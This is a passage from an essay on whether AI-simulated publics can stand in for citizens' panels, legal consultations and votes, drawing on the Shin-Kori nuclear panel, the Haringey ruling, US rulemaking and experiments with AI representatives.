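The simulation involved much less reading and discussion than the real forum. The agents read about 340 Korean characters from each side instead of a book, had no experts to question, and spoke only two to four sentences per round. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the models were small, cheap ones. A stronger model in a fuller simulation might do better. But the limited discussion can't explain the errors at the start, before either the agents or the people had read anything.

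### Agents that hardly need each other

The last column of the table comes from a control that Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, in which each agent still speaks in every round but sees only its own earlier statements. If agents change their minds because of other agents' arguments, the monologues should end with different results from the debates. The two were within 9 points of each other for all six models, and within 3 points for four of them.

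The researchers found the same in debates on other Korean policy questions, such as childcare and climate. In five of the six models, the final splits in groups of six differed on average by no more than half an agent between debates and monologues. Other agents' words still had some effect on individual groups, mostly on the one question that had divided the agents from the start.

Agents also changed sides far more often than people did. In the reactor debates, between 14 and 35 percent of agents ended on a different side from the one they chose after reading the summaries. Among panel members who arrived at the forum with a side, 3 percent switched. Some of the agents' movement was noise, since repeating the survey question changed between 5 and 30 percent of answers, depending on the model.

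Jang and colleagues then gave each agent an argument against its position and varied only the label naming its source. With GPT-6 Sol, 75 percent of agents switched sides when the argument had no label, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant. When it was labeled as the agent's own previous statement, 93 percent switched. In all six models, an argument attributed to another participant had less effect than the same argument without a label.

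One plausible explanation for the 93 percent is that the agents had no record of their earlier survey answers. An agent that finds a statement under its own name may take its position from that statement, which would not be a real change of mind.

Nobody ran the label test on the human panel, and people may discount their neighbours' arguments too. But there is evidence that they listen. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), the support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinion later shifted, especially when they justified their statements well.

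A government that read only the transcripts would have seen a respectful exchange of reasons and could not have told that it made little difference. Two other AI models scored the policy debates for quality, and the agents became more responsive to one another with each round. But groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high as ordinary debates on nearly every measure.

### Whether there was anything to estimate

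In deliberative theories of legitimacy, discussion does more than improve people's answers. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen holds that only free public reasoning among equals can justify the use of collective power. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a law is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. On these views, people form a considered public opinion by giving each other reasons.

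James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, made a more practical argument about Shin-Kori before the panel met. Ordinary polls, he wrote in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, can record opinions that don't exist. Many Americans once gave pollsters their views on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law the pollsters had made up. Few people have a reason to study nuclear power when their voice is one among millions, so a poll about reactors may record little more than what people remember from headlines.

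In July 2017 a model could in principle have forecast the panel's opinion before it existed, just as people forecast elections before anyone votes. Fishkin himself was asking about a hypothetical, "What would the people think, under good conditions for thinking about the issue?", and the panel was only a way to estimate the answer. Another random panel of 471 could easily have differed by 4 points, and three quarters of the people phoned did not volunteer. The six models forecast the result badly, but that doesn't show that other models or set-ups would also fail.

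Correctly predicting a panel's result doesn't give anyone the authority to settle the question. Suppose a model had forecast the 59.5 percent result in July 2017. Moon could have used the forecast to decide whether a panel was worth an $88 million pause, or to prepare his supporters for a broken promise. But he could not have told the opponents of the reactors that a group of citizens had heard their case and decided against it, because no citizen had heard it. Similarly, nobody may take the money of Rawls's gambler before the bet happens, even if they correctly predict that he will lose.

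The same complaint applies to the panel, since about 50 million South Koreans weren't on it. Cristina Lafont, the philosopher who objects to treating citizens as suppliers of information, also argues that citizens who defer to such a panel do so blindly. The best reply is that outsiders could follow the reasoning, because the committee published its minutes and the two sides debated on television. Researchers can publish a simulation's transcripts too, but the debate doesn't explain the verdict if the agents reach nearly the same one without hearing one another.

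The panel also had less authority than Moon's promise suggested, because its conclusion was legally only a proposal. Kim and Bae contrast the Shin-Kori panel with a 2018 panel on Jeju island, where 58.9 percent opposed opening a for-profit hospital. The governor said he would respect the decision, but two months later he allowed the hospital to open for foreign patients. The Shin-Kori result spared the government the cost of abandoning the reactors and supported its wider plan to use less nuclear power, while the Jeju result went against the governor's plan and threatened large losses. A government that follows a panel only when the result suits it is treating the panel as advice, and it could use a simulation the same way for much less money.

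Even a panel's considered judgment goes out of date. Polls reported by The Asia Business Daily in January 2026 found 69.6 and 61.9 percent in favour of going ahead with planned new reactors. Ordinary polls like these don't show what a new panel would conclude, but they are a reason to hold one before citing the 2017 panel's preference for less nuclear power.

### Whether the losers accept the result

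Democracies depend on losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to accept the result. Supporters of citizens' panels argue that people accept a defeat more readily if they, or people like them, had a fair chance to prevent it. Moon relied on this argument when he asked those who had supported his pledge to halt construction to respect the panel's recommendation, as World Nuclear News reported in *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

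The evidence from Shin-Kori is encouraging but weak. Panel members rated the fairness of the process 5.65 out of 7 on average, and those who thought it fairer were more likely to have changed their opinion. But the average includes members whose side won, and changing your opinion is different from accepting a decision you disagree with.

Beforehand, it was far from certain that both sides would accept the result. In a press release the day before the orientation, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) demanded that opponents of the reactors say whether they would accept the outcome, and accused them of threatening to walk out. Nine days later, the delegation for resuming construction (2017) accused the committee of seriously damaging the fairness of the process. The result gave each side something, since the reactors went ahead but the panel backed a shift away from nuclear power. That probably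 made it easier to accept than a clear defeat would have been.

In 2020, a panel on storing spent fuel at the Wolsong nuclear plant voted 81.4 percent in favour, a much larger majority than at Shin-Kori. Anti-nuclear groups still called the process invalid because it had excluded the citizens of nearby Ulsan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) had similarly criticised the lack of consideration for people who lived near the Shin-Kori plant. Consent seems to depend at least as much on who takes part as on the size of the majority.

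A simulation could include a persona for every village near a reactor, but the villagers would still have no chance to prevent a result they oppose. An accurate simulation might satisfy people who agree with its result, as the experiment on content moderation suggested. But a government needs the consent of people who disagree, and it can't tell them they had a say. None of these cases compares a real panel with a simulated one, so we don't know how much less willing people would be to accept a simulation's result.

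### What taking part does to people

Another argument for real panels is that they make people better citizens. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues measured how well participants in 19 forums reasoned as a group. Their index is high when people who share concerns also favour the same policies. It rose in the vast majority of forums, and most when organisers spent time building the participants into a group with shared norms of discussion.

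A real panel can educate its members, which a simulation cannot do, however accurate it is. Most Shin-Kori members agreed that the process had promoted democratic awareness and civic participation. They had volunteered, so they may have been easier to convince than other people, but they also did a lot of work. The participation rate for the online lectures was 92 percent, and most members would otherwise have had little reason to study the subject.

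The educational benefit directly reaches only 471 people, a tiny part of the country. It also doesn't require a government to follow a panel's conclusions, since the government could hold the panel to educate its members and take the decision from a model. But members would probably put in less effort once they learned that their conclusions changed nothing, so some of the benefit depends on giving them influence over the decision.

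A panel that helps people develop as citizens does not necessarily calm a dispute. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argues that deliberation can amplify conflict, because it lets ordinary citizens into disagreements among experts, officials and interest groups. It also argues against judging such processes only by whether they resolve conflict. If that is right, a government that uses a simulation to avoid this conflict is avoiding an argument that citizens were entitled to start.

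### Simulated arguments for real people

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments that people can then weigh. In the policy debates, GPT-6 Sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate. By the end, about three quarters of the agents had given reasons for both sides.

This use avoids much of the legitimacy problem, because nobody needs a mandate to make an argument. Suppose a model's output includes the argument that a long pause in construction would drive skilled welders into other jobs. A panel member can ask an expert whether that is true and ignore the argument if it isn't. It doesn't matter whether 5 or 50 percent of Koreans would have thought of it, so the model's poor estimates of public opinion do less harm.

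Many members of the Shin-Kori panel complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people, and that they spent much of it agreeing on their group's question. A list of arguments might have given them a first draft of that question and shown each side what its chapter of the book had left out.

We don't yet know whether models are good at this. Jang and colleagues had data on people's opinions but not on their arguments, so they couldn't check whether real people would raise the reasons the agents gave. A committee could test this by comparing a model's list of arguments with the recorded discussions of a real forum. It could count the arguments the model missed and ask panel members which of the arguments found only on the model's list were worth their time.

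The missed arguments are the bigger worry. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol personas the original survey questions, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of answers almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. Agents this similar may keep repeating well-known points. A resident who knows that the only road out of the village floods every summer may have an argument that does not appear in any training text.

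A committee might not need a simulated debate, since the sealed monologues scored at least as high as the debates on how well the agents justified their views. It could ask a model directly for arguments on each side. It should also leave out the personas, because attributing a fear to an invented 62-year-old fisherman near the plant makes it seem like a real person's testimony.

A committee would also do better to collect arguments from residents and panel members before asking a model what they have overlooked. Annotators who see a model's suggestions tend to adopt them, and panel members might do the same.

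## Public consultation and the legal duty to hear people

South Korea's president chose to hold a citizens' panel and could have decided on the reactors without one. The law requires many other officials to consult the people a decision affects. Haringey, a borough in north London, had this duty in 2012, and the way it consulted its residents led to a leading English ruling on consultation. In the United States, a federal statute imposes a similar duty on agencies that write regulations. The reasons behind these duties help show what a model could and couldn't do in people's place, though neither body of law was designed with simulated residents in mind.

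### How Haringey asked its residents

Until April 2013, the central government fully reimbursed councils for the relief they gave poorer residents from council tax, a local property tax. It then cut the reimbursement to 90 percent of the previous year's sum. Each council had to design its own relief scheme, after first consulting people with an interest in it. Haringey council's draft scheme passed the shortfall on to claimants below pension age, whose relief would fall by 18 to 22 percent. In its consultation document, the council explained the government's cut and asked how to share the loss among claimants. It didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or draw on its reserves.

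The decision affected around 36,000 households, according to Care England's *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey* (2022). The council received 1,287 responses, and only about 20 of them mentioned other ways to cover the shortfall. It went ahead with a cut of 19.8 percent for everyone except pensioners and disabled people. In October 2014 the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful, according to its official summary, *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014).

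The court relied on the four Gunning criteria, which come from a 1985 case in which a judge quashed another London borough's decision to close two schools.

1. Officials must consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage.
2. They must give enough reasons for the proposal that people can consider it and respond intelligently.
3. They must allow adequate time for this.
4. They must conscientiously take the responses into account when they make the final decision.

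The Court of Appeal had long endorsed these criteria, but *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2014) points out that the country's highest court had never approved them before.

### Why officials have to ask

Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, named three purposes of consultation. It tends to produce better decisions, because officials receive relevant information and test it. It spares people the sense of injustice they would feel if officials decided without hearing them. It also reflects "the democratic principle at the heart of our society", which he thought particularly relevant to a scheme for all the inhabitants of a borough.

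Lord Reed reached the same result for a different reason. In the extracts published in Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*, he argues that this statute's purpose was public participation, not fairness to individuals, because the council was setting general financial policy. Ordinary residents couldn't participate meaningfully without an outline of the realistic alternatives. Two other judges agreed with both opinions, so the case supports both reasons.

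An AI estimate of opinion can directly serve only the first of Lord Wilson's purposes, better decisions. A council that reads a good prediction of residents' objections may write a better scheme, but it hasn't heard any residents, and none of them has taken part.

Lord Reed also noted that English common law imposes no general duty to consult everyone a measure may affect. A duty to consult comes from a statute, a promise, an established practice or a sufficiently strong interest. If a council has no such duty and would otherwise have asked nobody, it can simulate residents' opinions without depriving them of anything they were entitled to. But if it has regularly consulted on such decisions, residents may have a legitimate expectation that it will do so again.

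American agencies write most regulations through a procedure called notice and comment, which Corcoran (2023) describes in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*. The agency publishes the proposed rule and lets interested persons submit written data, views or arguments, typically for thirty days. It then considers the submissions and explains the basis and purpose of the final rule. It doesn't have to answer every comment, but it must respond to significant ones, such as those that cast doubt on whether its position is reasonable. If it doesn't, a court can strike the rule down or send it back to the agency.

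Corcoran identifies four functions of this procedure. It makes decisions more accurate, lets courts hold agencies to account and adds democratic legitimacy to rules written by unelected officials. Fourth, it protects what the law professor Jonathan Weinberg calls "the right to be taken seriously", which matters to the commenter even if the comment doesn't improve the rule.

### Simulated comments against each requirement

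Suppose Haringey had replaced its consultation with 1,287 comments from personas of its residents. The first Gunning criterion protects people from officials who have already made up their minds. It seems the easiest criterion to meet with a simulation, because a council can run one on a rough idea months before it has a document fit to publish. But a council that has revised its draft through forty rounds of simulated comments may feel that it has dealt with the objections and be less willing to change the draft when real residents respond.

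The second criterion concerns what people can understand. Lord Wilson noted that members of the public, perhaps especially poorer ones, may need a more specific explanation than a local authority would. A model can answer questions about a 60-page financial document that most residents couldn't follow, so its answers don't show that the document was clear to them. Explaining a proposal to a model also doesn't inform residents about it.

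Adequate time for consultation makes little difference to a model that answers in seconds, but people need weeks to notice the proposal, talk to neighbours and work out what it would do to their own bills.

Under the fourth criterion, an official can read simulated comments conscientiously, but they aren't responses from the people the official had to consult. The statute required Haringey to consult "persons" likely to have an interest in the scheme, which on a plain reading doesn't include an AI persona of a claimant.

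The American procedure has the same obstacle at its second step, which gives interested persons a chance to comment. A model's arguments could matter more at the third step, because whether a comment is significant depends on its content. Suppose a model points out that a draft ban on a pesticide would also ban a flea treatment that animal shelters rely on. If a shelter had sent that comment, the agency would probably have to answer it. If only the agency's own model had raised the point, the agency could ignore it without anyone knowing. The shelter could, however, use a model to find the argument and submit it under its own name.

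### When few people answer

The argument for using an estimate starts with how badly real consultations measure opinion. Fewer than 4 percent of affected households responded to Haringey's consultation, even if each response came from a different household. In the United States, 42 rules issued in 1996 drew an average of 33 comments each. Corcoran cites studies in which businesses and business groups submitted most of the comments in most rulemakings, and concludes that comments rarely match the distribution of public opinion.

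A made-up example shows how misleading consultation responses can be. A council proposes to close a road to through traffic. Of the 10,000 residents affected, 7,000 support the closure and 3,000 oppose it. Angry people are more likely to write in, so 20 percent of the opponents respond but only 2 percent of the supporters do. The council receives 600 objections and 140 messages of support, so opponents make up 81 percent of the responses but only 30 percent of the residents.

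More responses wouldn't correct this. If both response rates doubled, the council would have 1,480 responses, and 81 percent of them would still be opposed. A model that put opposition at 40 percent would be off by 10 points, while the consultation is off by 51. If the council wants to know how many residents object, it should trust the model over the consultation.

The council could instead survey a small random sample of residents. If 21 residents chosen at random all answered, their average would typically miss by about 10 points, as the model did, and 100 residents would bring the error below 5. The council also couldn't know in advance that the model was only 10 points off, and Smith found that synthetic surveys estimated the American public's mood poorly. A small random survey is therefore a better remedy for self-selection in most cases, though some of the people chosen will refuse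 to answer.

Neither English nor American law obliges officials to do what most respondents to a consultation want. The 600 objectors may include everyone whose drive to the hospital would take ten minutes longer, and the council needs to hear about the longer drive even if they are a minority. Self-selection does the most harm when officials count responses as votes, or when the people with the most at stake don't respond. A model could help with the second problem by suggesting which groups are missing, so that the council can ask them.

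The weight the estimate deserves also depends on what makes consultation democratic. Corcoran distinguishes a majoritarian theory, on which decisions should follow the will of the majority, from a civic republican theory, on which officials should weigh competing reasons from everyone affected. Public comments already do little to make decisions follow the majority's will, so on the majoritarian theory an accurate estimate could be an improvement. On the civic republican theory, and on the deliberative theories behind citizens' panels, knowing how many people object does not replace an exchange of reasons.

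### New facts, objections and lawsuits

The court objected that Haringey had not told residents about other ways to cover its budget gap, such as raising taxes, cutting spending or using reserves. A model asked how a council could cover such a gap would probably have listed these options straight away, and in that respect it might have done better than the residents. But the council already knew about the options, and a list that officials generated for themselves would not have informed residents.

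Residents can also report things that the council doesn't know and that aren't in the model's data. Suppose a home carer whose hours change every week writes that the council recalculates her relief each time, so she gets three different bills in a month. A model's output may suggest that irregular pay causes problems, but it can't show that this council sent these bills unless somebody has already recorded it. An official can check her claim by looking up her account, which a simulated carer wouldn't have.

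People also comment to make officials face an objection. Weinberg traces the right to be taken seriously to the constitutional right to petition the government. In the early United States, Congress read petitions aloud and wrote reports on most of those it considered. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* suggests that if officials told people a model had predicted what they would probably say, many would ask whether anyone had really heard them.

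Real consultations often fall short of this ideal. American courts no longer interpret the right to petition as requiring the government to listen or reply, and an agency may disregard a comment that merely says "I oppose this rule". Someone who sends such a comment may get little more attention than someone whose opinion a model predicted. But the commenter could have sent evidence or an argument, and the agency might then have had to respond.

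A real comment can also become evidence in court. American judges compare an agency's explanation with the objections it received, and they can strike down a rule if the agency left a comment unanswered. A simulated comment has no author who can sue, and an agency that controls the model can rerun it until an inconvenient objection disappears. Winning in court doesn't always change the outcome, though. The UK Supreme Court ruled that Haringey council had misled residents, but declined to order a new consultation because it thought this would be disproportionate.

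### AI summaries of real comments

Some American agencies receive too many public comments. The Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million in 2017 on its rules for internet providers. Agencies are turning to AI to find duplicates, group similar comments and summarise them. Corcoran expects this to make decisions more accurate and easier for courts to review, but also to disadvantage minority positions and individual commenters somewhat.

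*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and read a summary on the same question. They rated how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers.

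The researchers also asked off-the-shelf models to give these ratings in people's place. They gave each model the person's opinion and the summary, but no model's ratings correlated with people's own above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48. Officials therefore shouldn't put much trust in a chatbot's answer about whether residents would feel that a summary represented them.

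Part of the disagreement may be noise, because only one person gave each rating. If people's ratings of the same summary on two occasions correlated at 0.5, even a perfect predictor would correlate with their ratings at only about 0.7. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The summaries represented minority opinions less well. For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and compared people who thought their view differed from most Americans' with everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for representing the first group on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. When the same opinions were split at random, the groups' scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The scores came from the small trained model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

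Opinions with unusual content also scored lower, such as one participant's argument that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Few of these opinions came from people who saw themselves as a minority. The lower scores for unusual content are the more worrying result for a consultation, because a single comment may contain a fact that would change the decision. Agencies could use the same technique to find unusual comments and have officials read them in full.

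### Governments that use synthetic publics

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built an app called Echo that lets officials simulate the public's reaction to draft announcements. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes how an officer pastes in a draft and personas based on transcripts of real focus groups respond to it. The team tried Echo on a sample announcement of a $2 billion scheme to co-fund raises for lower-paid workers. A persona of a small-business owner objected to the costs and the regulatory burden, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the funding ended.

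Echo could catch mistakes that officials overlook. GovTech Singapore gives the example of a British lockdown poster from January 2021 that showed women cleaning and teaching children while the only man sat on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days. But GovTech Singapore says Echo's personas do not represent public opinion or replace real feedback, and that it wants "sharper focus groups, not fewer conversations". Echo therefore helps officials prepare to consult people but doesn't fulfil a duty to do so.

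Evidence of wider use comes mainly from the trade press. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to their policies, but names none of them. Much of the article is about a test of how well models represent populations, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. Government Transformation's *Permission to go* describes Whitehall as "a hard sell" for Electric Twin, a firm that offers synthetic audiences, even though many of the firm's employees are former civil servants.

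Researchers are also developing such tools for governments. *Computational Social Simulations for Aiding Policy Design* outlines a National University of Singapore project to build and validate a platform that simulates public responses to policies, but describes the efficacy of these methods as unclear.

None of these examples shows a government using simulated comments to meet a legal duty to consult. eWEEK argues that simulated comments must not replace public input that a statute requires. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about simulated publics that substitute for participation or consent.

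### Conditions for using simulations in policy

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, April 2026) proposes rules for simulations that inform government decisions. Under these rules, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or use a simulation without accountability.

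Affected people would have to take part at three stages. They would help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. The developers would then check the model against those people's accounts of their experience. Before the results inform a recommendation, affected people would receive them in plain language, with an explanation of what the model can't capture, and have a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation. For accountability, an official record would name whoever made each important choice, and the body that commissioned the simulation would not control its validation.

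The design stage is hard to justify for a single decision. If Haringey had invited thirty claimants to several meetings to design a simulation, it could have asked them about the scheme directly, and it would still have had to consult everyone else. The design stage is easier to justify if a council reuses the model for many decisions, as Singapore's officers can with Echo's personas. But people who joined a focus group on wages may not have agreed to let personas based on their words react to a housing policy.

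This standard is also stricter than the law on real consultations. Luo and colleagues want affected people to shape the process, while the Gunning criteria let officials write the proposal and ask for comments. The stricter standard is reasonable if a simulation strongly influences a decision, because a simulated resident can't object to the question. It would be excessive for a tool like Echo if officials use it only to prepare for real focus groups.

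Their validation rule needs changing because it would treat any divergence between a model's output and a community's reports as a failure of the model. In the road example, opposition was 81 percent among the responses, 40 percent in the model's estimate, and 30 percent in reality. The model would fail under this rule even though its estimate was much closer to the true figure. A council should check estimates of how many people hold a view against a random sample. It should use people's own accounts to check whether the model has missed facts or reasons, since a single resident can be right about something nobody else has noticed.

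Luo and colleagues also argue that researchers have no independent truth against which to check simulations of how marginalised groups behave, because past discrimination shaped the historical data. This is a serious problem for predicting how people would respond to a new policy, but less so for estimating their current opinions, which researchers can check by asking them.

The right to contest is the easiest condition to put into practice. A council could publish the prompt, the results and the known errors alongside its draft, and invite residents to criticise them in the ordinary consultation. English law may not currently require this. The Court of Appeal has held that an authority doesn't generally have to disclose all the advice it receives, so a council might be able to keep its simulation private. Independent validation, for instance by a national statistics office, is also feasible,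 though a small council might not be able to afford it.

Contesting errors doesn't protect people from harmful uses of an accurate simulation. Luo and colleagues warn that a government could use a good model of immigrants' behaviour to design better services for them or to find the most effective way to deport them. Similarly, a council could test twenty versions of a cut and choose the one that would provoke the fewest objections, even if it did the most harm to people who rarely complain. Residents could discover this only if the official record included the rejected versions and the council's reasons for rejecting them.

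## AI representatives that vote for individual people

An AI representative is a model built to speak or vote for one identified person, unlike a simulated resident in a public consultation, who represents no particular person. The person represented may be able to instruct the model, correct it or switch it off. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) described a system in which people connected with a food charity trained models of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where each donation should go.

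### A vote on every food donation

The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors such as grocery stores, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff called dispatchers chose a recipient for every donation. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient, so 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry spares volunteers a long drive, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods then get less. Deciding how much farther volunteers should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood is a value judgment, and the researchers wanted the people involved to make it.

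The researchers recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance from the donor, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each feature. The resulting model scores a recipient by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Participants could also create a second model by setting the weights by hand. They then looked at sample decisions from both models and picked the model that better matched their beliefs.

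For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. The dispatcher sees the totals and how each group ranked the options, but still makes the decision.

The result can depend on how much each group's votes count. Fifteen participants completed every session: five volunteers, five people from recipient organisations, three staff members and two donors. In a made-up example, the volunteers' and donors' models rank a nearby pantry first, a middling one second and a distant, poorer one third. The recipient organisations' models have the opposite order, and the staff's models rank the middling pantry first and the distant one second. If every model has one vote, the middling pantry wins with 18 points, against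 14 for the nearby one and 13 for the distant one. If the volunteers' votes count triple, the nearby pantry beats the middling one by 34 points to 28. If the recipient organisations' votes count triple instead, the distant pantry beats the middling one by 33 to 28. All three results use the same perfectly accurate models, so the weights need a justification other than accuracy.

Participants trusted the finished system and considered it fair. When applied to past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. But the participants were volunteers who had worked with the researchers over the course of a year, so their trust is weak evidence of how outsiders would feel. The researchers built no models for the people who eat the food, because those people generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details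 for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, so the people with the greatest need still depended on someone else's estimate of what they wanted.

### Predicted votes on Brazilian policies

A model like the charity's can only weigh features that somebody listed in advance. A language model can also read a new policy proposal, which makes it possible to try AI representatives in politics. In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed a system called augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a software agent that votes on individual policies, so that nobody would have to accept a party's whole programme.

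*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well AI representatives might work. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The study trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation.

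The most accurate of the six models was right 76.7 percent of the time, and most of the others were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. However, all six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. Some predictions also changed when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

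The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The task was also harder than it needs to be. The models knew a person's general political orientation but none of that person's choices between proposals, so they could only predict what someone with that orientation would choose. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) cites a study in which agents based on interviews lasting several hours modelled people's behaviour with 85 percent accuracy.

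The predictions were more useful for estimating each proposal's overall popularity, which Gudiño-Rosero measured by the share of comparisons it won. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in popularity among all 267 participants. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75 percent. With a sample of 25 percent, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. A campaign that wants to know which proposals are popular could use such estimates. They are less suitable for deciding a vote on a single proposal, because the result may depend on a few percent of the votes.

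### How a model that is usually right can reverse a majority

Suppose 52 percent of voters favour a new tram line, and an AI agent votes on behalf of each voter. Each agent has an 80 percent chance of voting as its owner would, whichever side the owner is on. Supporters' agents then cast 41.6 percent of all votes for the line (0.52 × 0.80), and opponents' agents mistakenly cast another 9.6 percent for it (0.48 × 0.20). The tram line still wins, with 51.2 percent, although one agent in five votes against its owner's wishes.

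Equal error rates always shrink the majority in this way, but on average they don't reverse it as long as the agents are right more than half the time. In a small electorate, chance can still reverse it. With 1,000 voters and independent errors, the minority side would win about 17 percent of the time, but with 100,000 voters it would almost never win.

If the agents misread 25 percent of supporters and 15 percent of opponents, they are still right about 80 percent of voters overall. But the yes side now gets only 46.2 percent of the vote (0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.15), and the tram line loses. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the errors no longer cancel. Even misreading 18 percent of supporters and 15 percent of opponents is enough to reverse the result.

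Differences of this size are plausible, since the models in the Brazilian test were less accurate for some political groups than for others. An accuracy figure for the whole electorate would not reveal the problem. Officials who knew both error rates could correct the total by subtracting 15 from 46.2 and dividing by 0.6 (one minus the two error rates), which gives 52 percent again. But they would need real votes from a sample of people to learn those rates, and the correction would overrule the votes the agents had cast.

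The voting rule can also limit the damage. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that proportional rules are more resilient to AI biases and inconsistencies than majority rule. One such rule gives every voter control of an equal share of a city's budget, so smaller groups can fund their own projects. This is a good reason to try AI representatives on budgets before trying them in referendums, but proportional rules can't help with a yes-or-no question such as the tram line.

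### Agents that people can inspect and correct

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which the user can read and edit. It can then join debates on its own, write an opinion in the user's name and rank statements that agents propose as a common position. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and can name a winner even when a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

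Users can rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has contributed, and the site then recalculates the result. Each week, another model selects the recent contribution it rates most likely to misrepresent each user, and the site emails it to that user for review. Users have much more control over their agents than anyone had over the personas in a synthetic poll.

By May 2026, 159 agents had taken part in 140 debates. Low and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' opinions matched their users' views, so they checked how similar the opinions in a debate were to one another. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but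 it suggests that an agent that doesn't know what its user thinks may write what the model would produce for any user. Longer notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked. When a user corrected an agent's notes, the change affected future debates but not opinions the agent had already given on similar topics. The user had to find and edit those one by one, so mistakes take more work to fix when an agent has given more opinions.

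AI models rated the site's voting method the most representative of ten ways to produce a common statement. They based this judgment on the agents' opinions and notes, so if an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that matched the agent's opinions could score well and still misrepresent the user.

### A proof of fair representation

A single common statement tends to hide disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a short list of statements, chosen so that every large enough group with a shared view has one that reflects that view. Participants first describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how strongly each person would agree with any given statement and writes new statements that a group would support.

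Suppose there are 100 participants and room for five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. The model looks for a statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating, which is the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who agree with it most. The procedure assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has been assigned a statement.

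Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. In the example, this condition rules out cases such as a group of 20 people who would all rate some other statement 6 or higher, while each rates their own assigned statement below 6. If such a group existed, all 20 would have been available at the start of the round in which the first of them received a statement. At least 20 available people would therefore have rated some statement 6 or higher. The procedure picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, so everyone assigned a statement in that round must have rated it 6 or higher. That includes the member of the group, which contradicts the assumption that every member rated their assigned statement below 6.

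This protects dissent better than a majority label does, because a fifth of the participants can't be left off the list if they share a view. A group of one tenth could still be left out, since the guarantee would cover them only if the list had ten statements.

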